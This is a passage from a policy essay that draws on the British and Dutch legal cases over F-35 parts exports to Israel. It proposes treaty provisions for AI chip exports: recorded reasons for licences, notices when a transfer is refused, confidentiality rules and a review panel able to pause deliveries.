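Defenders of risk assessment can point to Britain's suspension of 30 licences, reported in the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. Al-Haq says its lawsuit contributed to the suspension. In the Netherlands, the clear-risk test gave the claimants a legal standard for challenging the minister, and direct exports to Israel stopped. Without any assessment, governments would have been freer to approve the sales, and critics would have had less evidence to use.

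The defenders have the better argument for keeping the assessment, but the critics are right that it can't be relied on to restrain a government with strong reasons to sell. Britain suspended licences where it thought the consequences were manageable, but kept supplying the F-35 programme because it thought the consequences of stopping would be too serious. The Dutch government also wanted to keep supplying the programme and stopped only after a court ordered it to. For chips, where a single sale can be worth billions of dollars, the assessment would need an outside reviewer.

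### Reasons in writing

A reviewer needs to know why the government approved a sale. The missing record in the Dutch case made this harder, while British officials had left a series of written assessments and advice that the judges could follow. A chip treaty could require the following:

> Before it authorises a transfer above the level in the annex, a Party shall record the test it applied, the evidence for and against the transfer, the measures it counted as mitigation and the reasons for its decision.

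Officials can write a record to justify a decision they have already made. They should therefore date each assessment and keep earlier drafts, so a reviewer can see whether a risk rating fell after a minister intervened. A one-page form could be enough for small sales.

Legislators may also want the record. In *Vragen van het lid Teunissen (PvdD) aan de Minister en de Staatssecretaris*, Teunissen (2025) asked the Dutch government to share its F-35 assessment and not only the outcome. A chip treaty should give parliaments at least a summary that explains which risks the government considered and why it thought them acceptable.

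### Telling other suppliers about a refusal

A buyer that one state refuses can apply to another. Suppose a dangerous buyer applies to five states, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly approving the sale. If their mistakes are independent, the buyer has a 41% chance of getting at least one approval.

EU governments already consult each other about refusals and share a confidential database, as an EU official told the ATT Working Group on Effective Treaty Implementation. A chip treaty could extend the idea to all its suppliers:

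> A Party that refuses a transfer of covered chips shall notify the other supplying Parties within five working days. It shall identify the buyer and its owners, the computing capacity requested and the ground for refusal. For three years, another Party shall not authorise an essentially identical transfer until it has consulted the refusing Party and recorded its reasons for disagreeing.

The second state could still approve the sale, because the first may have been wrong to refuse it. A notice should be valid only if the first state refused on a ground in the treaty, so that a state couldn't use notices to hurt a commercial rival. The buyer should be told about the notice and be able to correct mistakes, or one bad ownership record could shut an honest company out of every market.

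Notices would also weaken the argument that someone else will supply the buyer anyway. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected that argument as a matter of law, but it remains persuasive in politics. A minister who knows that the other suppliers must consult before selling has less reason to fear losing the sale to them.

### Protecting trade secrets

Licence files for chips may contain customers' names, prices, the layout of a data centre and details of its security. Rivals would value much of this, and thieves could use some of it. If companies expected the information to leak, they would tell licensing officers as little as possible.

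The treaty could require governments to publish only the destination, the total computing power, the listed harms they considered, any conditions and the decision. Even this might identify the customer if the destination country has only one large data centre. A government could therefore delay publication by up to a year if it explained the delay to the reviewers. The reviewers would see the whole file. They would have to promise confidentiality and have no financial ties to chip companies or cloud providers.

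Intelligence is harder to review, because a state may refuse to show it to foreigners. British courts have handled secret evidence by using special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who can see the evidence and argue for the party that can't see it. An international panel could do the same if the exporting state agreed to clear the lawyers. If the state refused, it should not be able to use the secret material to justify granting a licence. It could still use secret material to justify refusing a licence, since otherwise it might have to approve a sale to protect a source.

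### A panel that can question a licence

The Dutch Supreme Court's approach would suit an international panel. The panel would check how the state made its decision and could send it back, but the state would decide again:

> Any Party may ask the review panel to examine an authorisation above the level in the annex. The panel shall return the decision if the exporting Party applied the wrong test, ignored important evidence or failed to record adequate reasons. The exporting Party shall then decide again within thirty days and publish a summary of its reasons.

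The panel also needs the power to pause a sale. Al-Haq filed its claim on 7 December 2023, and the Court of Appeal ended the case 706 days later. A buyer with 50,000 H200s could complete about twelve training runs of 10²⁶ operations in that time. The Dutch claimants won their appeal after about three months, which is still long enough for one run.

If a complaint looks serious, the panel should be able to stop further deliveries within five working days. For chips already in use, it could ask the host state to keep the disputed customer below the annex level until the exporting state decides. Other customers would be unaffected. The pause should end automatically after 45 days unless the panel has returned the decision, because a longer pause could ruin a small company that has done nothing wrong.

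States might use complaints to delay their rivals' sales. The panel could reject weak complaints without asking for the file and limit how many complaints each state may make in a year. Its members should come from countries that neither supplied the chips nor host the data centre, and they should decide by majority so that no government has a veto.

Limiting complaints to states would leave out the organisations that brought both F-35 cases. The Dutch organisations could sue only because a 2020 change in the law opened the civil courts to them. According to Verfassungsblog, parliament had at first paid the exports little attention. Allies may also be reluctant to complain about each other. The treaty should therefore let independent organisations send evidence to the panel, which could open a case itself if the evidence was strong enough.

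The United States and China would probably resist even this limited panel. They might accept one that could only ask questions and publish its opinion, not pause deliveries. That would still improve on the ATT, under which a government doesn't have to explain a licence to anyone abroad. But it would do little about a large cluster, because the buyer could finish its work before the panel published anything.
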